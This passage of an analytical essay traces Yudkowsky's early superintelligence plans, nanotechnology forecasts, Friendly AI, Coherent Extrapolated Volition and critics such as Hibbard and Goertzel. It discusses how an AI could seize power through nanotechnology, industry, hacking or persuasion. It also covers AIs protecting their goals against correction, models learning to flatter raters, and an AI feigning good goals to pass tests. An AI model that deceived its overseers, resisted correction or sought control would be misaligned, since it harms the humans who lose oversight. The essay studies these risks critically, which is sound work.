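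*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes scientists who dreamed of revolutionary nanotechnology and then had to work out how to build it. Silicon has proved easier to work with than the diamond Drexler favoured. The Foresight Institute's essay *Singularity, part 4* estimated that a major, well-funded effort might produce limited laboratory prototypes in a decade. It expected no such effort and considered 2030 or even 2040 more likely.

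As of 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler. Yudkowsky had given a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, so his forecast was badly wrong. The error counts against his use of nanotechnology both as a deadline and as a means of control. If human researchers had been within ten years of an assembler in 2000, a much more intelligent mind might have needed only a few experiments to finish the job. The further away they were, the more work the program would have had to do itself.

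### Replacing experiments with thought

Yudkowsky still defends a version of this premise. He and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and its companion website has a page called *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* argues from biology. Algae are tiny solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day, and ribosomes can build almost any protein given the right instructions. Evolution produced all this through small random changes, without planning ahead, and proteins rely on forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, so an intelligent designer could presumably do better.

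The biological argument strongly supports the possibility of self-copying molecular machines, but it gives less support to the schedule in *The Plan*. If a program started with one gram of machines and needed a thousand tonnes, the machines would have to double thirty times, which would take a month at one doubling a day. *The Plan* allowed a few hours for this. To finish in five hours, the machines would have to double every ten minutes while also finding enough energy and raw material.

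The page says an AI would have to spend some time on physical experiments, but that this would probably not slow it much. It assumes the AI would think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, the AI would have the equivalent of 27 years to think about each one-day experiment. It could work out every implication of the last result and choose the most informative next test, so it might need ten experiments where human researchers need a hundred.

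AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is good evidence that software can replace a lot of laboratory work, because it quickly produces structures that used to take months or years to determine. But it learned from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had already worked out by experiment, and no comparable data exist on the reactions that would build diamond machinery. In December 1999, Yudkowsky himself accepted that progress on protein folding "doesn't translate directly" to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology.

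A program could also simulate the reactions, but accurate simulation needs much more computing as the system grows. With one of the most trusted methods in quantum chemistry, the computing needed grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons. Doubling the size of the system multiplies the work by 128, and a computer 10,000 times as powerful can handle a system less than four times as large. Chemists have methods that need less computing, and a superintelligence would probably find better ones, but it would still need some experiments to learn where those methods give wrong results.

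A superintelligence could therefore need far fewer experiments than people do, and ten rounds of one day each would be very fast. But nobody knows how many rounds it would need, and Yudkowsky's estimate of a couple of days leaves almost no time to respond to an unexpected result.

### Physical power without nanotechnology

A program might not need new machinery. It could earn money, persuade people to work for it, or break into computers that control equipment. *The industrial explosion*, a recent essay on how AI could transform manufacturing, describes a route in which AI systems first direct people's physical work, which it estimates could raise output tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the work and build more robots, doubling their number about once a year. Nanotechnology comes last, with machines that might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

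This is more plausible than the basement laboratory because it starts with existing factories and workers, but it is also much slower and very hard to hide. A project that controlled a thousandth of the world's industry and doubled its capacity every year would match the world's present capacity in ten years. A rival six months behind on the same path would have about 70 per cent as much.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a similar timescale. It argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in just a few years, and it lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the dangers. Governments would find it very hard to keep up, but they would know the change was happening, whereas in *The Plan* they learn of the project only when it is too late to act.

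The fourth premise can hold without nanotechnology if "quickly" can mean years. A project would then have to keep its lead for years while others could see what it was doing, which makes the third premise much harder to satisfy. It could avoid this by taking over what others have already built. A program that controlled a major country's armed forces, or had its government's support, would not need to out-produce the world. How fast it gained power would then depend on how well it could deceive or persuade people and how well they protected their computers, rather than on chemistry.

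## Who would choose the winning program's goals

The fifth premise is that if one program gained control of events by any of these routes, its goals would determine what happened next. Between 1998 and 2004, Yudkowsky changed his mind more than once about where those goals should come from. At first he thought the program's builders should not choose them at all.

### No laws for the AI

The contents list of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which Yudkowsky posted in September 1998, includes a section called "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories have built-in laws that require them to protect people, obey orders and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Yudkowsky called any such rule a "coercion". His directive was that designers should keep arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals out of the AI.

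The Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick objected that nobody can know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. He also thought nobody, least of all Asimov, had ever taken the Three Laws seriously. Yudkowsky replied that he heard about them all the time, and that he now had to worry about venture capitalists and managers as well as AI researchers. He believed absolute orders would drive an AI insane. The next day he reworded his directive as "No damn coercions and no damn lies". He thought designers should check the AI's reasoning about goals and make sure it knew it was fallible, then let it make up its own mind.

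Another list member, Michael Lorrey, suggested telling the AI to pursue its own long-term rational self-interest, because he expected decent behaviour to follow. Yudkowsky rejected this as one more human prejudice. He wanted the AI to have no basic rules, "not even to serve the truth".

An AI without rules would do good only if it could find out what was good. In January 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know whether blowing up a K-Mart store was actually wrong or just a matter of taste. He said he had no idea what the objective morality was, and gave this as his reason for wanting to build superintelligences. By August he was more confident, and thought that some goals were "true" as facts about the universe and that any rational system would arrive at them just as it would arrive at the speed of light. But he described no measurement that would reveal a goal, and physicists agree about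 the speed of light because they can measure it.

The AI needed a reason to act before it had found these goals, and Yudkowsky's "interim goal system" was meant to supply one. It considered two possibilities, that some goals have value and that all goals have zero value. He didn't write the argument as an equation, but it is easy to do so. Let *p* be the probability that some goals have value, and *V* the expected benefit, in that case, of having a superintelligence to identify them. The expected value of becoming superintelligent is then

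*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pV*.

As long as *V* is positive, this is above zero however small *p* is, so an AI that doubted whether anything mattered would still have a reason to improve itself.

The weak point in Yudkowsky's equation is that it treated human extinction as no loss if no objective values existed. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out that a goal can have value to one person and none to anyone else. A mother who wants her children to live loses something real if an AI kills them, even if the universe contains no moral facts. Yudkowsky's two possibilities left out her loss.

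Yudkowsky had built in one safeguard. If the interim reasoning collapsed, for example because the AI decided that life was pointless, the AI would have no reason to act and would shut down. He called this a "fail-safe" design and thought it vastly safer than Asimov's laws. The safeguard would work only if the AI ended up with no goal, so it would not stop an AI that reasoned its way to a harmful one.

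Yudkowsky (1999) made his most detailed argument against fixed goals in *Comparative AI disasters*, which compared two imaginary AIs. Both had the Elisson design and a set of precautions. Nick Bostrom's AI also had a built-in goal, to maximize joy, with no reason attached. Yudkowsky's had the interim system, in which every goal rested on a chain of reasons. Yudkowsky then supposed that both AIs redesigned the part of the program that stored their goals. His own AI could translate its reasons into the new format and rebuild its goals from them, but Bostrom's might take its unexplained goal for a leftover from the old format and drop it.

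This is a good argument for giving an AI the reasons behind its goals, but it doesn't show that an AI would discard a goal that came without reasons. An AI whose goal is joy can foresee that dropping the goal will lead to less joy. Yudkowsky later accepted this, which made the choice of goals much more serious, because an AI that protects its goals instead of outgrowing bad ones may make its designers' mistakes permanent.

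### Who would decide under *The Plan*

In *The Plan*, Yudkowsky has the seed AI improve itself until it "can decide what to do next". The engineers would decide how to build it and when to run it, and he gave no board, government or vote the power to overrule them. He wanted supporters to oppose regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed. He called the ethics of leaving "the average guy" out of the Singularity "somewhat moot", since everyone would hear about it eventually.

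Yudkowsky did not expect the engineers' values to matter much. In March 1999 he wrote that he would do nothing irrevocable without enough superintelligence to reach the same truth whatever ideas he had started with. He allowed that very advanced minds might still depend on their starting conditions, but he worried more about a newly transhuman mind running amok.

Yudkowsky also did not promise that the truth would be good for people. That month, in a message that Billy Brown quoted on the list, he put humanity's chances with the superintelligences at a "fifty-fifty coinflip". He still preferred the coinflip because he thought it ten times as likely to turn out well as all the other happy outcomes put together. His *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) helps explain why he could accept such odds, since it describes humanity's role in the cosmos as "to become or create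 our successors".

### Friendly AI

In September 2000, Yudkowsky paused work on *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write what he expected to be a small paper on goals. The paper became *Creating Friendly AI*. When he announced it eight months later, it was 740 kilobytes long, more than twice the length of everything else in the design (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*).

He no longer relied on the AI to find good goals from a blank slate. Its programmers would give it the goal of helping people and not harming them, but would tell it that their description of that goal might contain mistakes. The AI would treat what they wrote and said as evidence about what they were trying to describe.

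Suppose that the AI is 90 per cent sure that its programmers would approve of some action, and then one of them objects. If programmers object to 95 per cent of bad actions and 5 per cent of good ones, the chance that the action is good falls to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

The figures are invented, but they show why the Friendly AI would welcome correction. It learns from the programmer's objection that it was about to miss its target, whereas an AI that took its written goal as final would see the objection as an obstacle. The Friendly AI could also examine how it came to have its goals and discount anything caused by a typing error.

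The AI would have to keep this attitude while rewriting itself. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) explained why it might want to. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI that wants to help people has the same reason to reject a change that would make it stop wanting to.

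An AI that tries to keep its goals could still damage them by mistake. The 2010 paper described a million successive changes to the code, none of which could be allowed to be catastrophic. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the goals, they would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving all the changes. For a 99 per cent chance, the risk per change would have to be about one in a hundred million. Testing can't establish a figure that low, which helps explain why the Institute turned to mathematical proof.

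The design also requires goals that are stable enough to survive a million changes but open enough for a programmer to correct, and these requirements conflict. Yudkowsky tried to meet both by making the stable part a description of how to learn what is good. If that description is wrong, though, the AI will protect the error and may interpret every later correction in light of it.

### Making the programmers not matter

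In June 2002 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that he had written *Creating Friendly AI* to answer the question "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?", although people usually took it to be about how to stop AIs from turning on their makers. He wrote that a small group building a seed AI stood in for humanity, and that it would be "deeply immoral to steal" the Singularity by building their own morals into it. He said the group should choose a method it would be comfortable seeing a different group use, and he called this the Law of Programmer Symmetry.

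Yudkowsky gave an example of how an AI might move from its programmers' morals to something more general. The AI first learns which decisions the programmers approve of. It then works out what causes those decisions and finds that many of the causes are peculiar to each person, but that some, such as the pleasure people take in helping others, are common to everyone. In its model, it changes the strength of that pleasure from one programmer's level to a typical or very high one. If the programmers recognize the resulting philosophy as better than their own, the AI has learned something that did not depend on who they were. Yudkowsky thought the AI should be launched when its moral judgment seemed to the programmers to be far above their own.

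The final test is the weak step, because the programmers still decide what counts as better. A team that admired obedience might reject the more altruistic version and approve a more obedient one. The method removes differences between programmers who already agree on what counts as moral improvement.

### The Sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky also described the Sysop scenario, in which a successful Friendly AI might be a superintelligence that served as an "operating system" for all the matter in the solar system. The operating system on a shared computer lets users do what they like with their own files but stops them from deleting anyone else's. The Sysop would likewise let people do as they wished with what was theirs, but an attempt to hurt someone against their will would fail, as if it were against the laws of physics.

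Yudkowsky summarized the aim as ending involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity. By 2002 he saw freedom as the central good, and life, truth and joy as things people should be free to value. A person's wish to die would override the value he saw in their life. He offered the Sysop as a guess at what a Friendly AI would choose, and the programmers were not supposed to build it in.

The obvious objection to a Sysop is that it would be a dictator. *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, a blog post summary, describes a Foresight Institute event around 2001 at which Yudkowsky proposed the idea to five people, who enjoyed arguing that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. One attendee's memory of a talk more than twenty years earlier is weak evidence of what anyone said, but the objection doesn't depend on it. A Sysop could leave people almost entirely alone and still be impossible to remove.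 Its rules about what belongs to whom would also settle many questions that people now argue about, such as who speaks for a child.

### Planning for an early takeoff

Much of *Creating Friendly AI* assumes that an AI could improve suddenly and early. Yudkowsky chose this assumption for safety, and explained it with a toll bridge. A conservative planner would assume that few people will use the bridge when estimating its income, but would assume far more traffic than expected, most of it heavy trucks, when deciding how strong to make it.

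The SL4 post of August 2001 applies this reasoning to the hard takeoff. As a precaution, Yudkowsky told designers to be ready for one during the first two of his three stages, though he thought a later start more likely. A cautious forecaster, by contrast, should assume that humanlike intelligence will arrive only in the third stage, after a great deal of work.

Yudkowsky used the designer's assumption to set practical deadlines. The whole structure of the Friendliness system had to be in place before the AI rewrote itself in machine code or showed real creativity in modelling itself. The work should be finished by the start of a hard takeoff. If it wasn't, the AI needed at least a goal of keeping its ascent under control. He thought most technical features could go into a fairly early AI, before it understood much about what they were for.

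The reasoning is sound as long as nobody quotes the designer's assumption as a prediction. But engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching early versions fail. If any early version might start improving itself rapidly, they have to get the most important features right before seeing them work.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (May 2004), Yudkowsky replaced his earlier account of what a Friendly AI should aim for. The paper starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

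The proposal extends this to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed. Yudkowsky named three possible obstacles. "Spread" is uncertainty about what someone would want, "muddle" is conflict among their wishes, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to them as they are now.

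He wanted the strength and clarity of people's preferences to count, rather than a simple majority vote. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He gave no formula, but if each person's strong preference counted seven times as much as a weak one, the smaller group would win by 70 to 60. Stopping something would also take less agreement than making something happen. If people's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI was supposed to leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut down.

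The proposal was meant to repair several faults in other plans, including his own. One was that any list of moral principles leaves things out. Yudkowsky pictured human values as a sum of a few hundred parts,

*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*₂₄₅,

and imagined programmers who wrote ten commandments to cover the first ten. Even if the AI followed these perfectly, it would ignore the other 235. It might keep people safe, for example, and take away their liberty. A fixed list would also stop moral progress. An AI with the explicit values of 1800, the 2010 paper noted, might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

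Yudkowsky also saw a fault in the Sysop scenario. He wrote that he had once been the kind of libertarian who would rule out even the smallest touch without consent, but was no longer sure. An AI that granted each person's wishes separately could not later change how it divided people up or how their wishes affected one another. He also warned that an AI that extrapolated only what a six-month-old wants might turn the child into a very intelligent infant and never let it grow into a human adult. Humanity could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one, but not back. He therefore proposed starting with the collective version, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace.

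He also hoped to remove a motive for fighting. If an AI gave its makers no advantage, nobody would gain much by building it first or seizing it. The essay kept the Sysop's short list of background rules as a guess at what would make "a Nice Place to Live".

Yudkowsky recognized that this could go wrong, and thought it a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would turn out to want to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He considered letting someone he called the Last Judge look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it, and if they disliked the result, they could try perhaps two other versions. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. He worried that people would enjoy arguing about the outcome too much to work on the technical problem, so he required members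 of the SL4 mailing list to donate $10 for 48 hours of such discussion.

Yudkowsky's proposal defines a goal but gives no method for computing it. It also relies on people's wishes coming closer together as they learn more. That seems likely when their disagreement is about facts, but two people who know the same facts may still want different things. He accepted that humanity might want nothing in particular.

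### A tool in place of an agent

Billy Brown had questioned the whole project in December 1998. He agreed that no group of people could impose lasting constraints on a mind that rewrites itself, but concluded that this was a reason not to build one (Brown, 1998). He proposed adapting Yudkowsky's design into a very powerful tool that was not sentient. It would improve more slowly than a seed AI, but people could have it much sooner. They could use it to solve problems, including how to enhance human intelligence, before any AI was in a position to take over the world.

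Yudkowsky replied the same day that the features Brown wanted to remove were too central to useful intelligence to leave out. He expected someone to build the full version eventually, especially if the code of a limited one was in circulation. He also needed a seed AI before nanotechnology arrived, and Brown thought nanotechnology was much further off than he did.

The next day Brown said he was only asking people to be careful about the order in which they built the parts of a sentient AI, not to give up on building one. They could start with a program that wrote code and sell it to pay for the research. A month later he listed conditions necessary for a single super-AI to become a serious possibility. One was that nobody wrote a program that could code as well as a human programmer until computers were much faster than the human mind. The code-writing program he proposed would have made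 this less likely, because people would have had early, limited versions on slow machines.

Brown was right about the business. Companies now sell AI systems that write code, and the income helps pay for more capable ones. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how long such systems would remain tools. Customers want programs that can carry out long tasks without supervision, so the same companies have given their systems more independence. Brown's order of work provides more time, but somebody has to use it to decide what goals the later systems should have.

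### Hibbard and Goertzel

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 that AIs should learn their behaviour from human happiness. Simple programs would learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and a more intelligent AI would get a reward whenever these programs detected it. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He compared it to a neural network that was supposed to find tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In a note in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Yudkowsky admits that the tank story may never have happened.

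Hibbard answered that the comparison did not apply to reinforcement learning in general. By 2004 he had replaced his first proposal with a two-layer one. People's expressions of agreement would train the AI to recognize happiness, and the happiness it recognized would train its actions. When they argued again in 2006, Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard could always appeal to another, unspecified algorithm that didn't have the problem. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem.

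Hibbard's two layers resemble the way companies now train language models. People compare answers, one network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions are used to train the model. This produces useful models, but they also learn to give answers that raters like better than the truth. Hibbard's method can correct such faults as long as people can object and the AI has to accept their corrections. Continued feedback helps much less in the case that worried Yudkowsky, where a program has already taken control.

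Ben Goertzel, who later led the open-source project OpenCog, called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, but he came to doubt that anyone could prove an AI to be Friendly. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) warned that the difficulties might be insurmountable. A proof would first require a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have never managed to define human morality formally. It would probably also require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. Goertzel and Pitt instead looked for ways to make Friendliness more likely.

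They were right about the difficulty, but whether better odds are good enough depends on how AI develops. If many AIs improve gradually, people can live with an occasional bad one. If the first to take off determines the outcome, a 90 per cent chance of good goals leaves a 10 per cent chance of disaster with no second attempt. The philosopher Colin Allen made a simpler complaint in a response printed with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. He compared Yudkowsky's advice to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is hard to fault but not very practical.

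### May a small group decide for everyone?

Yudkowsky approached this question in 2004 by asking what advice he would give al-Qaeda terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. Neither he nor they would want the other to write their own morals into it. Each would tell the other to distrust their present opinions and take the whole of humanity into account. He proposed to follow that advice himself.

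This is a fair test of a set of goals, but it gives no one outside the team a say. The programmers would choose the method of extrapolation, appoint the Last Judge and decide when to start. Yudkowsky conceded that leaving decisions to humanity "is still a decision". People would also have to take the team's word for what it had built, since a group that wanted power for itself could make the same claim. Hibbard thought developers should represent the interests of all future humans and be open about their work. *Creating Friendly AI*, by contrast, gives regulation a minus sign in its assessment of policies.

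Samantha Atkins, a member of the SL4 list, asked why humanity should accept a solution from outside itself when it could learn to improve itself. Yudkowsky described his proposal as emergency first aid that would give people time to grow up. He was willing to have the Institute and its donors bear the moral responsibility.

Whether there is an emergency depends on the other four premises. If some program will soon take control in any case, a careful team that refuses to choose the program's goals leaves that choice to a less careful team. If no single program will take control, governments and the public have time to take part, and the team has no good reason to act alone.

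### What Yudkowsky took back

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky traced his mistake to age sixteen, when he came to believe that he only had to build a powerful self-improving program and "wave it cheerily on its way". He wrote that he didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty, which would be in late 1999 or 2000. That December he described the error as a belief in "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He blamed it partly on relatives who had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought they were wrong about people, and arguing against them led him to his mistaken belief about AIs.

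His memory does not quite match the record. In March 1999 he called the outcome a coinflip, which he would not have done if he had believed that benevolence was inevitable. He seems to have been surer that a superintelligence would be right than that it would be kind to people.

Yudkowsky dated a further change in his thinking to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realizing what they would really have done. He had known for some time that goals mattered but had not changed his plans enough to reflect it. He wrote that following the best available argument was no protection, because nature was "still allowed to say 'So what?' and kill you". He concluded that he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build a Friendly AI.

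Shane Legg, an AI researcher who would co-found DeepMind two years later, commented that Yudkowsky's strategy was risky. He argued that solving Friendliness was harder than building an AI. If the Institute insisted on solving it first, somebody else would probably build an AI before the Institute did, and the Institute's work would not affect the outcome. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a module to be added afterwards, because "Do the right thing" is the whole AI. Both points are strong, and together they imply that the winner will probably not have solved Friendliness.

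Yudkowsky eventually drew much the same conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares still hold that a superintelligence could overpower humanity and that its goals would then determine the future. But they now call for an international ban on building one, rather than for a small team to build it first, because they think nobody using anything like present methods can choose a superintelligence's goals.

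The argument is that developers train AI systems rather than design them in detail. Training rewards a system for what it does, so the system may end up wanting something its developers did not intend but that happened to produce the rewarded behaviour. The main comparison is with human evolution, which selected people for having surviving children, yet people invented contraception. On this view, a superintelligence would understand what its makers had wanted but would not necessarily care.

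In 2002 Yudkowsky hoped for a method that would produce a good AI no matter who the programmers were, but by 2025 he expected any programmers to produce a fatal one. He had already written in 2004 that a designer's intentions were irrelevant without a technical solution, so the main change was that he had given up hope of finding one in time.

The comparison with evolution shows that training can produce unintended goals, but not how often. Human brains evolved without anyone inspecting them or correcting their goals along the way, whereas developers can do some of both with an AI. They can also test a system before they release it. But Yudkowsky and his colleagues pointed out in 2010 that an AI with bad goals might pass the test by imitating a good one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.
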